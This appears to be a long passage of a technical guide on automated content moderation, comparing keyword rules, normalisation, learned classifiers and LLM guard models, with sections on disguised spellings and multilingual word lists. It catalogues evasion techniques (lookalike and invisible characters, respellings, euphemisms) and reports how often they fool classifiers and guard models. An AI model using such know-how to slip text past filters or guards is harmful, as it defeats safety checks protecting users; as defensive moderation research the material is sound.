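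TikTok's solution was a router, a first stage that uses less compute and decides which videos go to the large model. Staff and clustering programs choose a bank of "seed" videos that represent known kinds of violation. The router compares each new video's embedding with those of the seeds, instead of checking a list of forbidden words, and sends only similar videos to the large model. Staff can add seeds to cover a new kind of violation without retraining the router, much as a moderator adds words to a keyword list.

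The router removed 97.5% of the traffic, and the whole system used 1.5% of the computation needed to run the large model on every video. In a live trial on 12 types of violation, the platform acted automatically on 41% more videos, and precision also improved.

The 97.5% figure measures savings, not accuracy. A router that discarded the same share of videos at random would save as much computation, but it would also discard 97.5% of the violations. Judging the router requires knowing its recall. Wang and colleagues drew their 50,000 test videos from those the router had already selected, so the test could not show what it had missed, and they acknowledge that it may miss violations. The live results show that the combination found more than TikTok's existing moderation did, but not how much harmful material the router missed. A keyword filter in the same position would also need its recall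 measured.

A service that runs its own language model could reduce the computation needed for a first check even further. The *Reflex-Guard* pipeline spent nearly all its time producing the embedding, and the classifier took only two or three milliseconds. A language model produces similar lists of numbers, called activations, at every layer as it reads a prompt. A small classifier trained on those activations could score the prompt without a separate model reading it. This would add a few thousand multiplications, compared with billions for each word the language model reads. The method needs access to the model's internals, which customers of a commercial service normally don't have. It also doesn't avoid the computation needed to read the prompt, whereas a rule can reject a prompt before the model starts.

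### Three meanings of predictability

If cost doesn't decide the choice between a filter and a classifier, predictability might. Predictability covers several properties. A check is repeatable if the same text always gets the same result. It is foreseeable if a person can work out the result without running the check. Its updates are contained if they change only the results the operator meant to change.

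Rules give the same result for the same text as long as nobody changes the list or the software, except that a regex with a time limit may time out on a busy server when it would otherwise have finished. A classifier is also repeatable if its weights and threshold stay the same, apart from rounding differences that matter only for scores almost exactly on the threshold. Language models normally generate text with some randomness, which the operator can turn off, as Majumdar and colleagues did. Even then, rounding can vary with the other requests in a batch, and a small early difference can sometimes grow over a long chain of reasoning. A vendor may also update a hosted model, whereas an operator with a copy of the weights can keep using the same version.

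A short keyword rule's decisions are easy to predict and, for the same reason, easy to trace afterwards. Anyone can see that a rule for "kill" will match the question about a frozen process. Regexes are harder to predict. Cloudflare's rule passed a review by people who worked with such rules every day, and Mishra's sensible-looking repair to a secret scanner stopped two rules from catching keys. An operator can run a text through a classifier and see the result, but can't predict it by reading the weights.

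It is harder than it looks to predict how a language model will apply a written policy. Dong and colleagues gave models rules that allowed general insults in a chat about esports (competitive video gaming) but forbade them in shopping reviews. GPT-4.1's precision was 0.72 under the shopping rules and 0.51 under the esports rules, which the researchers attribute to models reacting to offensive words even when the rules permitted them. Part of the drop is probably due to a lower base rate of violations, which would have reduced precision anyway, because the esports rules allowed general insults, the most common violation in the test set.

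The Bluesky test gives clearer evidence because the policy changed while the posts stayed the same. On a random sample of posts, Llama Guard 4 had an F1 score of 0.14 with its built-in list of harmful categories and 0.24 when Majumdar and colleagues replaced that list with Bluesky's policy. Llama 4 Scout, the general model they used as a baseline, scored 0.44 with the same policy, a gap that someone who had read only the policy would not have expected.

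Adding a word to a simple blocking list can change the result only for texts that match it. The operator can therefore search last month's messages for the word and see every one that the new rule would have blocked, including any it would have blocked wrongly. This guarantee weakens when rules have exceptions or depend on one another, and it doesn't cover how long the rules take to run.

Retraining a classifier offers no such guarantee, because it adjusts weights that affect the scores of all texts. Changing the threshold is more predictable, since raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 can only release texts that score between those values and cannot flag new ones. Adding one of TikTok's seed videos is somewhere in between. It should mainly affect videos that resemble the seed, but nobody can list the words or images that count as a resemblance.

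The effects of editing a written policy are harder to predict. Majumdar and colleagues tested four versions of Bluesky's policy, with different amounts of detail, on 1,000 random posts. Gemma 4's decision on whether to flag a post was the same under all four versions for 95% of the posts, and Qwen3.5's for 96%. Each model therefore changed its decision at least once on roughly 40 to 50 posts, while people had judged only 27 of the 1,000 to be violations. Many of the changes were improvements, since the added detail brought the models closer to human judgments, but the operator could not have listed the affected posts beforehand by searching for a word.

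## Handling disguised spellings

Keyword rules are predictable, so users who learn that a platform blocks a word can respell it and try again. In an early large-scale example, Instagram users adopted respelled hashtags after the platform stopped returning search results for some tags that promoted eating disorders and put warnings on others. *Thyghgapp* (Chancellor et al., 2016) examined 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014, including posts under the respelled tags.

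Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn't Help* (2016) reports that posts under the respelled tags discussed self-harm, isolation and suicidal thoughts more often than posts by the wider community. This comparison can't establish the headline's further claim that banning words "makes it worse", because the people who sought out the respelled tags may already have been more seriously ill. The researchers suggested leaving the tags searchable and adding links to organisations that offer help. Some users later avoided hashtags and other textual clues altogether, according to *Community Guidelines and the Language of Eating Disorders on Social Media* (2018), so a word list had nothing to match.

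### Kinds of disguise

People disguise words in roughly six ways:

- Misspelling drops, swaps or repeats letters, as in "killlll".
- Lookalike characters replace a letter with one that resembles it, such as the Cyrillic "а" in place of the Latin "a".
- Inserted characters break up a word with spaces, punctuation or characters that have no visible shape.
- Sound-alikes keep the pronunciation, as in "nite" for "night". In Chinese, the writer can pick another character that sounds the same.
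- Abbreviations keep only the initials, as in "stfu".
- New slang and euphemisms give a new or ordinary word a meaning that insiders know, such as "pot" for marijuana.

Disguises further down this list leave less of the original word for a program to work with. The first three leave it more or less recognisable on the page, while a euphemism keeps none of its letters or sounds. In *Beyond Surface Forms*, Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026) sort coded language more finely, into 11 mechanisms and 33 subtypes, and note that one expression can combine several of them.

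A disguise also has to remain readable to its audience. *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (2026) describes a test of seven language models on 700 examples of COVID-19 misinformation, disguised to five degrees. As the disguise got heavier, the models detected less of the misinformation, but they also understood less of it. Human readers may understand heavy disguises better than the models, particularly if they belong to the group that invented the disguise.

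### Why listing the variants fails

Adding each new spelling to the list can require thousands of entries for a single word. Suppose a banned word has six letters, and readers will accept four forms of each, the plain letter and three lookalikes. The word then has 4⁶ = 4,096 spellings. If users can also put an invisible character in any of the five gaps between letters, each gap doubles the total, which brings it to 131,072.

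A list of 500 such words would need about two million entries, even without the invisible characters. An Aho-Corasick automaton could still search for all of them in one pass, so the main problem is maintenance rather than speed. Nobody can review a list that long, and it is never finished, because a fifth form of just one letter adds another 1,024 spellings of a word.

A regex can cover all 4,096 spellings by listing the four permitted characters at each position, but its author has to do the same for every other word. Normalisation rewrites text into a standard form before matching. The program stores 18 replacements, three for each letter, and changes every lookalike back to the plain letter. All 4,096 spellings become the same word, which needs only one entry in the list, and the same replacements work for those letters in any other word.

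The program should normalise a copy of the message and keep the original, because moderators need to see what the user wrote and rules that detect access keys have to check the exact characters. The program also has to normalise the keywords in the same way as the messages, or the two may no longer match.

### Unicode's compatibility form

Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to each text character, contains many variants of the same letter or digit, including full-width Latin letters for use beside Chinese characters, circled numbers, superscripts and a single character for "fi". A typical pipeline first converts the text to Unicode's compatibility form, NFKC, which replaces these variants with their plain equivalents. The rule for "kill" then matches the word even if it was written in full-width letters.

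The Unicode Consortium suggests compatibility forms for loose matching, but its *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) warns against applying them blindly to arbitrary text. It compares using them to converting text to lower case, which helps identify a word but loses information.

This step distorts numbers the most. "10⁶" becomes "106", and "1¼" becomes "11⁄4", or eleven quarters, because the whole number joins the numerator. A number followed by a superscript footnote mark gains a digit. A regex that looks for digits can therefore match a number the writer never typed, but without this step it might miss a card number in full-width digits.

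### Invisible and inserted characters

The second step removes invisible characters, which rejoins any word that a user has split with them. Most English text loses nothing, but some languages need these characters. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026) gives the example of a Persian string that means "a letter" with an invisible character in the middle and "names of" without it. After this step, a rule for either expression would match both. Publishing the stripped copy would also misspell the Persian, which is another reason to keep the original.

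Visible separators are harder to handle because ordinary writing is full of them. A program that deletes every space will find a swear word in "this hit". This is a version of the Scunthorpe problem in which the swear word spans two harmless words.

A narrower step joins only runs of single letters, so "k i l l" becomes "kill" and "this hit" stays unchanged. It can still turn someone's initials into a word, and it misses words split in half. It is also of little use in scripts without spaces between words.

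### Lookalike characters

The compatibility form leaves the Cyrillic "а" alone, because Unicode treats it as a separate letter and not as a variant of the Latin one. Merging the two requires a table of lookalikes. Unicode publishes one with about 6,565 characters, according to the developer paultendo, in *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*. For text that runs from left to right, a program uses the table to reduce a string to what the standard calls its skeleton:

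1. Separate accented characters into letters and accents.
2. Remove invisible characters.
3. Replace each remaining character with its prototype, a character or short sequence that represents everything resembling it.
4. Separate the accents again, in case the replacements have introduced new accented characters.

The standard counts two strings as confusable if they have the same skeleton. For example, "scope" in Latin letters has the same skeleton as the five Cyrillic letters that look like it.

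The Unicode Consortium designed this test for identifiers such as usernames and domain names, where a false alarm may only mean that someone must choose another name. It produces more false alarms in running text. For example, the table treats "m" as "rn" because the two look alike in many fonts, so "pom", short for a Pomeranian dog, has the same skeleton as "porn". If one character resembles a second and the second resembles a third, the method also merges all three, and the Consortium acknowledges that this may make the test "overly inclusive".

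Genuine words in other alphabets can also be mistaken for English ones. The Russian word "сор", meaning litter, matches the English "cop" once lookalike letters are merged. An operator can avoid this by merging lookalikes only in words that mix alphabets, but the filter will then miss disguised words written entirely in Cyrillic letters.

The order of the steps can also change the result. paultendo reports 31 characters that Unicode's lookalike table and its compatibility form convert differently. One is the long s (ſ) of old printing, which the compatibility form turns into "s" and the lookalike table turns into "f". If a transcription of Shakespeare's song "Where the bee sucks" keeps the long s, applying the lookalike table first produces a swear word, while applying the compatibility form first correctly gives "sucks". A developer who filters old books for training data could lose harmless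 pages this way.

### Repeated letters and near misses

The fourth step shortens repeated letters. If the program reduces every run to a single letter, "killlll" and "kiiill" both become "kil", and so does the keyword "kill". But "good" also becomes "god", and a rule for "boob" also matches the name "Bob".

A gentler version shortens only runs of three or more letters, reducing them to two. English words almost never have the same letter three times in a row, so this avoids flagging the name Bob, but it turns "kiiill" into "kiill", which doesn't match "kill". Either version should skip digits. Otherwise the test card number 4111 1111 1111 1111 shrinks to a few digits and the card rule misses it.

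Approximate matching comes last and handles misspellings that can't be listed in a table ahead of time. It usually uses edit distance, the smallest number of single-letter insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one word into another. "Kil" is one edit from "kill", but so are "will", "bill", "hill", "ill" and "skill". There are 229 strings of English letters one edit away from "kill", and many are everyday words.

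Approximate matching is safer for longer words. Hardly anything is within one edit of "methamphetamine" except its plural and its misspellings. An operator can therefore allow near matches only for words above a certain length, and escalate those matches instead of blocking them.

Edit distance is poor at catching sound-alike spellings. "Nite" is three edits from "night", far too many to allow in a five-letter word. A program can compare the words' approximate pronunciations instead, but then "knight" also matches "night".

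### Euphemisms

None of these steps changes "pot", which contains no lookalike or invisible characters, repeated letters or misspellings. A rule for "pot" has the same problem as the rule for "kill", because it matches sentences about soup as well as sentences about marijuana.

Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Euphemism Detection and Identification for Content Moderation*, used the surrounding sentence instead. Starting from a list of plain terms, such as the formal names of drugs, their program looked for euphemisms in forum posts:

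1. It found sentences containing the plain terms and hid those terms.
2. It discarded sentences that gave too little information about the missing word. "This 22 year old former ___ addict" was worth keeping, but "Why is it so hard to find ___?" could be about anything.
3. It asked a language model to fill in the blanks and ranked the words that the model suggested.

At best, 40–45% of the top 20 suggestions were known euphemisms. The true figure was probably somewhat higher, since the program also found euphemisms missing from the researchers' list. A second program then matched each euphemism to the plain term it stood for.

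This can alert moderators to a new term early, but adding "pot" to a blocklist would still block recipes. The term is more useful in a rule that escalates matches, or as an example for a classifier that uses the whole sentence. The people using the term may also replace it once a platform acts on it.

Language models can now look for coded language directly. Firoozfar and colleagues gave three of them 2,000 posts from TikTok and Bluesky and asked whether each post contained any. With only general instructions and a few examples, the models achieved a macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for coded and uncoded posts) of 0.77 to 0.82. Adding descriptions of the 11 mechanisms to the prompt raised this to 0.82 to 0.84. The descriptions also helped on 800 Chinese reviews, without adaptation.

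Two older kinds of classifier, which learned from words or short strings of letters, scored only about 0.67 on posts collected with different search terms from those used in training. A moderator whose list covers last year's codes faces a similar problem. Even with the descriptions, the language models found only 59–66% of the coded expressions themselves. The task was easier than moderation in one respect, because the models had to decide whether a post was coded but not whether it broke a policy.

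### Disguises in otome game communities

How much normalisation can achieve depends on which disguises people use. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome*, counted the disguises used in communities for otome games (romance games with male love interests, made mainly for women). They collected 620,045 posts from the Chinese platform Weibo and from Reddit, including posts about other games for comparison, and used language models to find the toxic ones. They then extracted the words the models had given as reasons, which they call toxic spans, and sorted the distinct spans by type of variation.

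| Type of variation | Share of Weibo spans | Share of Reddit spans |
|---|---:|---:|
| Community slang and memes | 26.49% | 16.17% |
| Abbreviations | 6.58% | 5.11% |
| Sound or visual substitution | 5.03% | 0.33% |
| Emoji | 1.79% | 1.16% |
| Any of these | 39.89% | 22.77% |

Nearly 40% of the distinct toxic spans on Weibo used a variation, but two-thirds of those were slang. Only one in eight involved substituting sounds or shapes, which is what normalisation is meant for.

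The 40% doesn't measure deliberate evasion, because the slang includes words like "salty" and "simp", and people type "stfu" to save time as well as to avoid filters. The study also counted each distinct span once, however often it appeared. The 2023 study of moderation software by Wang and colleagues gives a lower figure. Annotators read 2,000 messages from existing collections, mostly of spam and abuse, and judged whether anyone had altered the text on purpose. Of the 1,476 toxic messages they found, 121 (8%) were deliberately altered.

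Zhang and colleagues describe their figures as lower bounds because their models could not count disguises they failed to recognise. The models' known errors included sound-alikes and abbreviated swear words. However, excluding deleted posts could have pushed the figures up. If Weibo had already removed many plain insults, the remaining posts would contain an unusually high share of disguised ones.

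The study also proposes a normalisation layer to run before existing classifiers, with one module for each type of variation:

- The slang module starts with about 320 Chinese and 85 English terms missing from standard word lists. Each week, a program would collect new words that had become common, a language model would assess them in context, and a person would review the candidates.
- The abbreviation module expands initials into the phrase they most probably stand for and has the classifier score the message again. It flags the message if only the expanded version looks toxic.
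- The substitution module converts Chinese characters to pinyin, the standard spelling of Mandarin in Latin letters, and looks for the same pronunciation as a known vulgar term. It also uses Unicode's lookalike table.
- The emoji module is a classifier that judges from the surrounding text whether an emoji stands for an insult.

Only the second and third modules normalise text in the strict sense. The first is a word list with scheduled updates, and the fourth is another classifier.

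Zhang and colleagues suggest that the layer could substantially reduce the 19.8% of toxic Weibo posts that their detector misses, but they didn't test it or estimate how many harmless posts it would flag. That number could be large because Mandarin has only about 400 syllables, ignoring tones, so many innocent words sound like a vulgar one. Abbreviations are ambiguous too. For example, "sb" stands for a Chinese insult and, in English dictionaries, for "somebody".

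### Learned classifiers and altered characters

Altered characters also mislead learned classifiers. A language model reads text as tokens, which are common words and pieces of words. A familiar word is often a single token, but one strange character can break it into pieces that seldom appeared together in the model's training data. Peng and colleagues' guard model was more robust than regexes against altered jailbreaks, but they had trained it on many variations of the attacks.

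Wang and colleagues measured the problem with metamorphic testing, which finds errors without labelling every test case. The tester changes an input in a way that should not change the output. If readers still recognise an altered message as the same abuse, it should get the same verdict as the original, and a different verdict reveals an error. The researchers defined 11 kinds of change, based on real messages, and applied them to toxic text in English and Chinese.

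Three commercial products, each in its worst case, let through between 51% and 84% of the altered messages. Academic models let through up to 91%. After one academic model was retrained on altered messages, its error rate fell to between 0% and 5.9%, and its accuracy on the original test stayed the same. The products have presumably changed since 2023, and the retrained model was tested only on the kinds of change it had seen in training. The test is still useful because an operator can repeat it after every update, on both the word list and the classifier.

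Retraining may not prepare a classifier for the next kind of alteration. *ContiGuard* (2026) introduces a dataset that separates nine kinds of alteration, so researchers can check whether a detector adapts as each new kind appears. Most earlier datasets either left out altered text or mixed all the kinds together.

Normalisation can help without retraining. Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, tested it on a small Polish classifier for hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm. Their program merges lookalike characters, rejoins spaced-out letters, shortens repetitions and changes symbols back to letters, but leaves numbers and web and email addresses alone. The researchers altered 520 harmful prompts in six ways. On average, the alterations lowered the classifier's macro F1 across the five categories from 0.496 to 0.405, and normalisation brought it back to 0.473.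 The alterations changed 8.7% of the classifier's decisions without normalisation and 3.0% with it. The program completely undid the lookalike attack but recovered only about half of the loss when several alterations were combined.

Górski and colleagues call this a partly closed loop, since they wrote both the alterations and the program that reverses them. The classifier had also seen some of the same alterations in training, so they might have reduced another model's accuracy more before normalisation. Because all 520 prompts were harmful, the test could not show whether normalisation made the classifier flag more harmless text, which is the main risk of merging and collapsing characters.

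If a developer also normalises the training data, the classifier never learns what altered text looks like. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026) describes a detector of AI-written text whose earlier version normalised text both in training and in use. The later version trains on raw text and normalises only the text it classifies, which the researchers found worked better.

The disguise itself can also be evidence, and normalisation erases it. In *Countering Malicious Content Moderation Evasion in Online Social Networks*, Huertas-García, Huertas-Tato and colleagues (2023) trained a model to mark camouflaged words in five European languages, regardless of meaning. It reached a weighted F1 score of 0.88, although the researchers' own software had generated the camouflage. A service could use such a model to escalate disguised messages, but it should not treat a disguise as proof of abuse, because some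 people disguise words for other reasons. Gamers, for instance, have long replaced letters with numbers for style. The Korean dataset in *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* (2025) allows for this by including disguised versions of neutral sentences as well as toxic ones.

A detector can also ignore the words. In *Conversational Networks For Automatic Online Moderation*, Papegnies, Labatut and colleagues (2019) used chat logs from a French online game to map who was talking to whom around each message, then trained a classifier on the shape of that network. Its F1 score was 0.84, compared with 0.72 for the team's earlier text-based system. Respelling words can't fool it directly, but the full version also uses the replies that follow a message, so it can't stop the message from appearing.

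## Extending a word list to other languages

A rule for "kill" works only in English, unlike a rule for payment card numbers, which works on a message in any language. A word list translated to cover another language tends to miss most violations, even when every translation on it is correct.

### Why a translated list fails

A dictionary usually lists one form of each word, but people also type the other forms. The Finnish for "to kill" is "tappaa", but "I'll kill you" is "tapan sinut", so a whole-word rule for "tappaa" misses the threat. A rule for words that start with "tapa" would catch it, but would also match "tapaan sinut", which means "I'll meet you". Whoever writes the list therefore has to add "tapan", "tapat", "tapoin", "tappoi" and the other forms one by one.

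Whole-word matching also requires the program to know where words end. Chinese has no spaces between words, so a simple filter has to match strings anywhere, and the Scunthorpe problem returns. If a platform in China bans 台独, short for Taiwanese independence, the filter also catches 一台独立服务器, "a standalone server", where 台 ends one word and 独 begins the next. Software can split the text into words first, but it makes mistakes, and sound-alike substitutions cause more of them.

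Word boundaries can also fail in languages that put spaces between words, such as Hindi. Python's standard regex library doesn't count Hindi vowel signs as parts of words, so a rule for कम ("less") with `\b` at each end also matches the start of कमी ("shortage").

Hindi is usually written in Devanagari, but many people also type it in Latin letters, without a fixed spelling. मार डालूँगा ("I'll kill") may appear as "maar dalunga" or "mar daloonga". Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested HurtLex, a list of offensive words that its makers had translated semi-automatically from Italian into more than fifty languages. Its Hindi entries are in Devanagari. It flagged none of the Hindi test sentences in Latin letters, whether harmless or hateful, so its false positive rate alone would have made it look perfect.

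Other messages mix languages. "Main tumhe kill kar dunga" ("I'll kill you") is a Hindi sentence with an English verb. A filter that identifies the language of each message and applies only that language's list will miss it. German speakers also inflect the English verb as if it were German. "Gekillt" ("killed") matches neither a whole-word rule for "kill" nor one for the German "töten".

Applying every list to every message catches more of these, but it creates a new kind of false positive. The English insult "slut" means "end" in Swedish. "Maar", which is Hindi for "hit" or "kill" when written in Latin letters, means "but" in Dutch, so a rule for it would match a large share of all Dutch messages. Normalisation can add more collisions, because it shortens "kill" to "kil", which is Dutch for "chilly".

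### Meta's rule on "shaheed"

A word can also have meanings that its usual English translation lacks. English speakers often translate the Arabic "shaheed" as "martyr", but Meta's *Expanding Free Expression Across Cultural and Civic Discourse* (2025) describes it as an honorific with various meanings, also used for people who die honourably or unexpectedly.

Meta used to remove any post that applied the word "shaheed" to someone on its list of dangerous individuals, which includes terrorists. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, notes that Meta made no exception for posts that reported on these people, discussed them neutrally or condemned them. Meta acknowledged that it might be removing a lot of speech that did not praise anyone, particularly speech by Arabic speakers. It began to reconsider the rule in 2020, could not agree internally on a new one, and consulted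 the Board in February 2023.

The Oversight Board's *Meta Must Loosen Restriction on Online Speech in Arabic-speaking and Muslim Communities* calls "shaheed" Meta's most censored word and describes the resulting censorship as widespread and unnecessary. The Board advised Meta to remove posts using the word only if they also contained signals of violence or broke another rule. Engadget's *The Oversight Board weighs in on Meta’s most-moderated word* quotes the Board as having "strong reason to believe" that Meta had removed a substantial amount of harmless material. The Board based this judgment on the word's many meanings rather than on a measured error rate. Meta's rule was also narrower than a plain keyword rule, which would have matched the word no matter whom it described.

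### Toxicity lists for 200 languages

In 2022 a Meta team building a translation system for 200 languages published a list of toxic words for each language. The team wanted to detect translations containing an insult or obscenity that was not in the original.

In one project, professional translators worked from an English list that came with each entry's part of speech, subject, register and dictionary definition. They could add inflected forms, replace an ambiguous word with a phrase of two or three words, and suggest around forty terms that had no close English equivalent. A second translator could then review the list.

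The lists average 271 entries, but the median is 143. Heavily inflected languages raise the average, with 2,534 entries for Czech and 2,004 for Polish. The shortest list has 36 entries and the longest has 6,078.

The team preferred lists because training a classifier takes many labelled examples, which most of the 200 languages lacked. It also cited studies in which classifiers wrongly associated the language of under-represented groups with toxicity, and it valued lists because anyone can read them and see why a text matched. It accepted that the lists would miss insults made of ordinary words, and it warned against assuming that they could moderate content, since they would match a Wikipedia article on human biology.

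The team tested the lists on English comments, 13.8% of them toxic, and on machine translations of those comments. The English list found 71% of the toxic comments with 63% precision, and the French list found 64% with 60% precision. Across the languages that the system translated reasonably well, the lists found an average of 23% with 56% precision. Some insults may have disappeared in translation, which would make the lists look worse than they were. The team attributed the especially low scores in Hindi and Telugu partly to trouble splitting text into words.

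### A human check of the hits

In *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale*, Costa-jussà, Smith and colleagues (2022) translated 472,991 English sentences built from templates, such as "I am a disabled parent", into 164 languages. For seven of these languages, one of them in two scripts, a native-speaking linguist checked every translation that contained a listed word. The last column of the table is calculated from the published counts.

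| Language | Hits | Wrong hits | Wrong hits as a share of all hits | Wrong hits as a share of harmless translations |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Catalan | 158 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Spanish | 1,827 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| French | 898 | 1 | 0.1% | under 0.001% |
| Basque | 4,802 | 45 | 0.9% | 0.01% |
| Kinyarwanda | 5,264 | 313 | 5.9% | 0.07% |
| Western Persian | 1,192 | 427 | 35.8% | 0.09% |
| Chinese (Simplified) | 49 | 29 | 59.2% | 0.006% |
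| Chinese (Traditional) | 0 | 0 | none | 0% |

The paper calls the fourth column the "false positive rate", but its denominator is the number of hits, so it is one minus precision. The last column gives the usual false positive rate, which ranks the languages differently. Simplified Chinese has the worst precision, but its list wrongly matched only 29 of nearly half a million translations, about a tenth as many as the Kinyarwanda list. The paper also counts five languages below 1%, but one of them is Traditional Chinese, where the list matched nothing, so its precision is undefined.

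Costa-jussà and colleagues attribute wrong hits to entries that are toxic only in some contexts, like "prick" in English. They doubt that the amount of toxicity in a language's translations explains the high rates, because the Simplified Chinese translations had little and the Persian ones had a moderate amount. Repetition probably widened the gap. Each descriptive term appeared in about 780 sentences, so one ambiguous entry could produce hundreds of wrong hits.

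The low error rates also depend on the test sentences, which produced many toxic translations. On translations of ordinary formal prose, the same eight lists matched only 37 sentences, and 32 of those matches were wrong.

The linguists also read 255 to 280 unmatched translations per language, looking for missing forms of listed words. They found them in 8 of 276 French sentences and 7 of 279 Basque ones. This doesn't measure recall, because they ignored toxic words that had never been on the list. The study left out 27 languages, including Hindi, Tamil, Thai and Burmese, because the software could not reliably split their text into words.

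The lists also had some success in filtering training data. For a translation model, each training example is a pair of sentences, and the researchers dropped pairs that had more listed words on one side than on the other. After this filtering, the number of listed words the detector found fell from 1,167 to 129 in Basque translations and from 2,320 to 247 in Spanish, with almost no change in translation quality. However, the researchers used the same lists for filtering and counting, so the test could not show what happened to toxic words missing from the lists. Lists are also unusually well suited to this task, because the other sentence in the pair shows whether a listed word belongs.

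### MuTox against the lists

Two years later, a learned classifier outperformed the lists on transcribed speech. For *MuTox*, Costa-jussà, Coria Meglioli and colleagues (2024) collected short recordings in 30 languages and had native speakers label them. Their classifier uses embeddings that are comparable across languages, so it can apply what it learns in one language to another.

On average, the lists had an F1 score of 0.19 and the classifier had 0.38. To compare recall, the researchers set the classifier's threshold for nearly every language so that its precision was at least 30%, or equal to the list's if that was higher. At these thresholds, the classifier found 58% of the toxic sentences, while the lists found 35% with an average precision of 17%. A version of the classifier trained only on English and Spanish found 42% of the toxic sentences in the other 28 languages.

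The lists caught nothing in Mandarin or Urdu, where the classifier caught 16% and 92% of toxic sentences. In Finnish and Polish, the lists caught nearly nine in ten toxic sentences, but more than four-fifths of the sentences they flagged were not toxic. The lists' recall was above 80% for profanity but much lower for hate speech and threats. Mild insults such as "stupid" and "fool" were among the worst English entries.

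The researchers used the lists to help choose which recordings to label in the 28 languages. That probably raised the lists' recall and lowered their precision, because it added both toxic and harmless sentences that contained listed words. Errors in the automatic transcripts would also have made exact matching less accurate. The 0.19 is therefore a poor guide to how a list would perform on typed chat.

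### Guard models in languages with little training data

In 2022, ready-made classifiers existed for English and a few other languages. Guard models can now classify text in almost any language. Their results are useful in many of the languages that once had only a word list, but in others they are little better than guesses.

*SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models in seven languages of Southeast Asia, using translations corrected by fluent speakers and prompts written by native speakers. On general prompts, a score that combines precision and recall across all thresholds was on average 5.7 points lower than in English. Tamil and Burmese had the lowest scores.

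Larger drops appear in two other tests. *SEA-Guard* (2026) reports results by language for guards that check a model's answers. In *UbuntuGuard*, Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026) built conversations and written policies from questions by experts in six African countries, then translated them into ten African languages. The main counterevidence comes from *IndicGuard*, in which Bramhecha, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) trained a small guard on English and ten Indian languages. The three tests differ, so scores are comparable only within a row.

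| Guard model | Source | F1 in English | F1 in other languages |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | *SEA-Guard* | 79.5 | 56.6 in Burmese |
| ShieldGemma 2B | *SEA-Guard* | 42.2 | 3.1 in Burmese |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | Abdullahi and colleagues | 97.3 | 78.3 across ten African languages |
| CultureGuard 8B | Abdullahi and colleagues | 86.8 | 67.0 across ten African languages |
| IndicGuard 4B | Bramhecha and colleagues | 89.1 | 87.9 across ten Indian languages |

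Llama Guard flagged 7.4% of harmless answers in both English and Burmese, so its lower Burmese score comes from violations it missed. ShieldGemma flagged almost nothing in Burmese.

In the African test, about half of the conversations broke the policy, because the researchers generated them in pairs. A guard that flagged everything would therefore score about 67, the same as CultureGuard. Models misjudged more than 40% of conversations in Nyanja and Luganda, their worst languages, compared with 24% in Swahili. Larger models didn't always score higher. The 120-billion-parameter version of gpt-oss-safeguard scored only 52.0, while DeepSeek-3.1, a much larger general model, had the highest score at 80.6. These tests don't include the strongest models of late 2026, which might do better still.

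*IndicGuard* shows that training can close most of the gap. Nine of its ten Indian languages are among the 27 that the human check of the word lists had to leave out. It also scored between 75 and 84 on prompts in six languages absent from its training data. But the test prompts were machine translations from English, which don't read like what people write. There is also very little evidence on overblocking. Bramhecha and colleagues report no wrongful refusals on a standard set of 450 prompts, but their percentages are consistent with counting only one of the 450 as harmless.

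Translated training data can cause overblocking. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) at first translated only its harmful examples. The guard learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of harm, and it flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty. *HaloGuard 1.0* fixed this by including both harmful and harmless examples in every language.

Text in a script unusual for its language remains a weak point. Sabadin and colleagues also tested guards on hateful sentences without slurs or profanity. In nine of their eleven languages, Qwen3Guard 8B missed 9–24% of these sentences and PolyGuard missed 1–6%. In Hindi written in Latin letters, Qwen3Guard missed 77% and PolyGuard 40%. PolyGuard also flagged more than half of the harmless sentences in every language, though the researchers had chosen ones that resembled hate. Both guards were built to check requests to language models, not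 to detect hate speech. The researchers work for or advise a company that sells a different kind of detector. There is little other evidence on text in unusual scripts, as *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) acknowledges. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026) makes a similar point about Bangla in Latin letters.

A list would not have caught those sentences either, since they contain no slurs. Where a guard is weak, the extra content a list catches is most likely to be plain obscenities and known slurs. None of these tests combined a list with a guard in Burmese or Nyanja, so how much more a list would catch there is unknown.

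### A procedure for each language

An operator who still wants a list in another language can build and test it as follows:

1. **Start from the policy, not the English list.** Ask at least two native speakers who know how the platform's users write to list the words that break the policy, with any harmless meanings. They can use the English list afterwards to look for gaps, but should leave an entry blank if it has no real equivalent. Meta's team found that translators could otherwise feel obliged to supply something for every entry.
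2. **Narrow the ambiguous entries.** Replace them with phrases of two or three words where possible. Escalate hits on the rest to a reviewer who reads the language.
3. **Generate the forms.** A program or language model can produce the inflections, the spellings in each script that users type, and borrowed English words with local endings. A native speaker then strikes out forms that are also ordinary words. In Finnish, "tapan" stays and "tapaan" goes.
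4. **Check how the software splits words.** Use the same regex engine that will run the rules, and include sentences in which a listed string spans two harmless words.
5. **Look for collisions.** Run the list over ordinary messages in every other language on the platform. Limit colliding entries to messages in their own language, even though this will miss some mixed messages.
6. **Test each language and script separately.** Use messages that its speakers wrote, and report wrongful hits and missed violations side by side. If the usual error rate is 10%, Sabadin and colleagues calculate that about 200 cases per language give an 80% chance of detecting one language with a rate of 20%. Detecting a rate of 15% takes about 800. These numbers apply separately to harmless and violating messages. With only 100 cases in each of ten languages, the best and worst would differ by about nine points on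 average even if the filter served all ten equally well.
7. **Run the guard model on the same messages.** Keep the entries that catch violations the guard misses, and repeat the comparison when the guard changes.

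## Measuring overblocking before a rule goes live

Before a rule goes live, an operator can estimate how much harmless text it will block. It also helps to know why the rule matches that text, because each cause needs a different fix.

### Causes of wrongful matches

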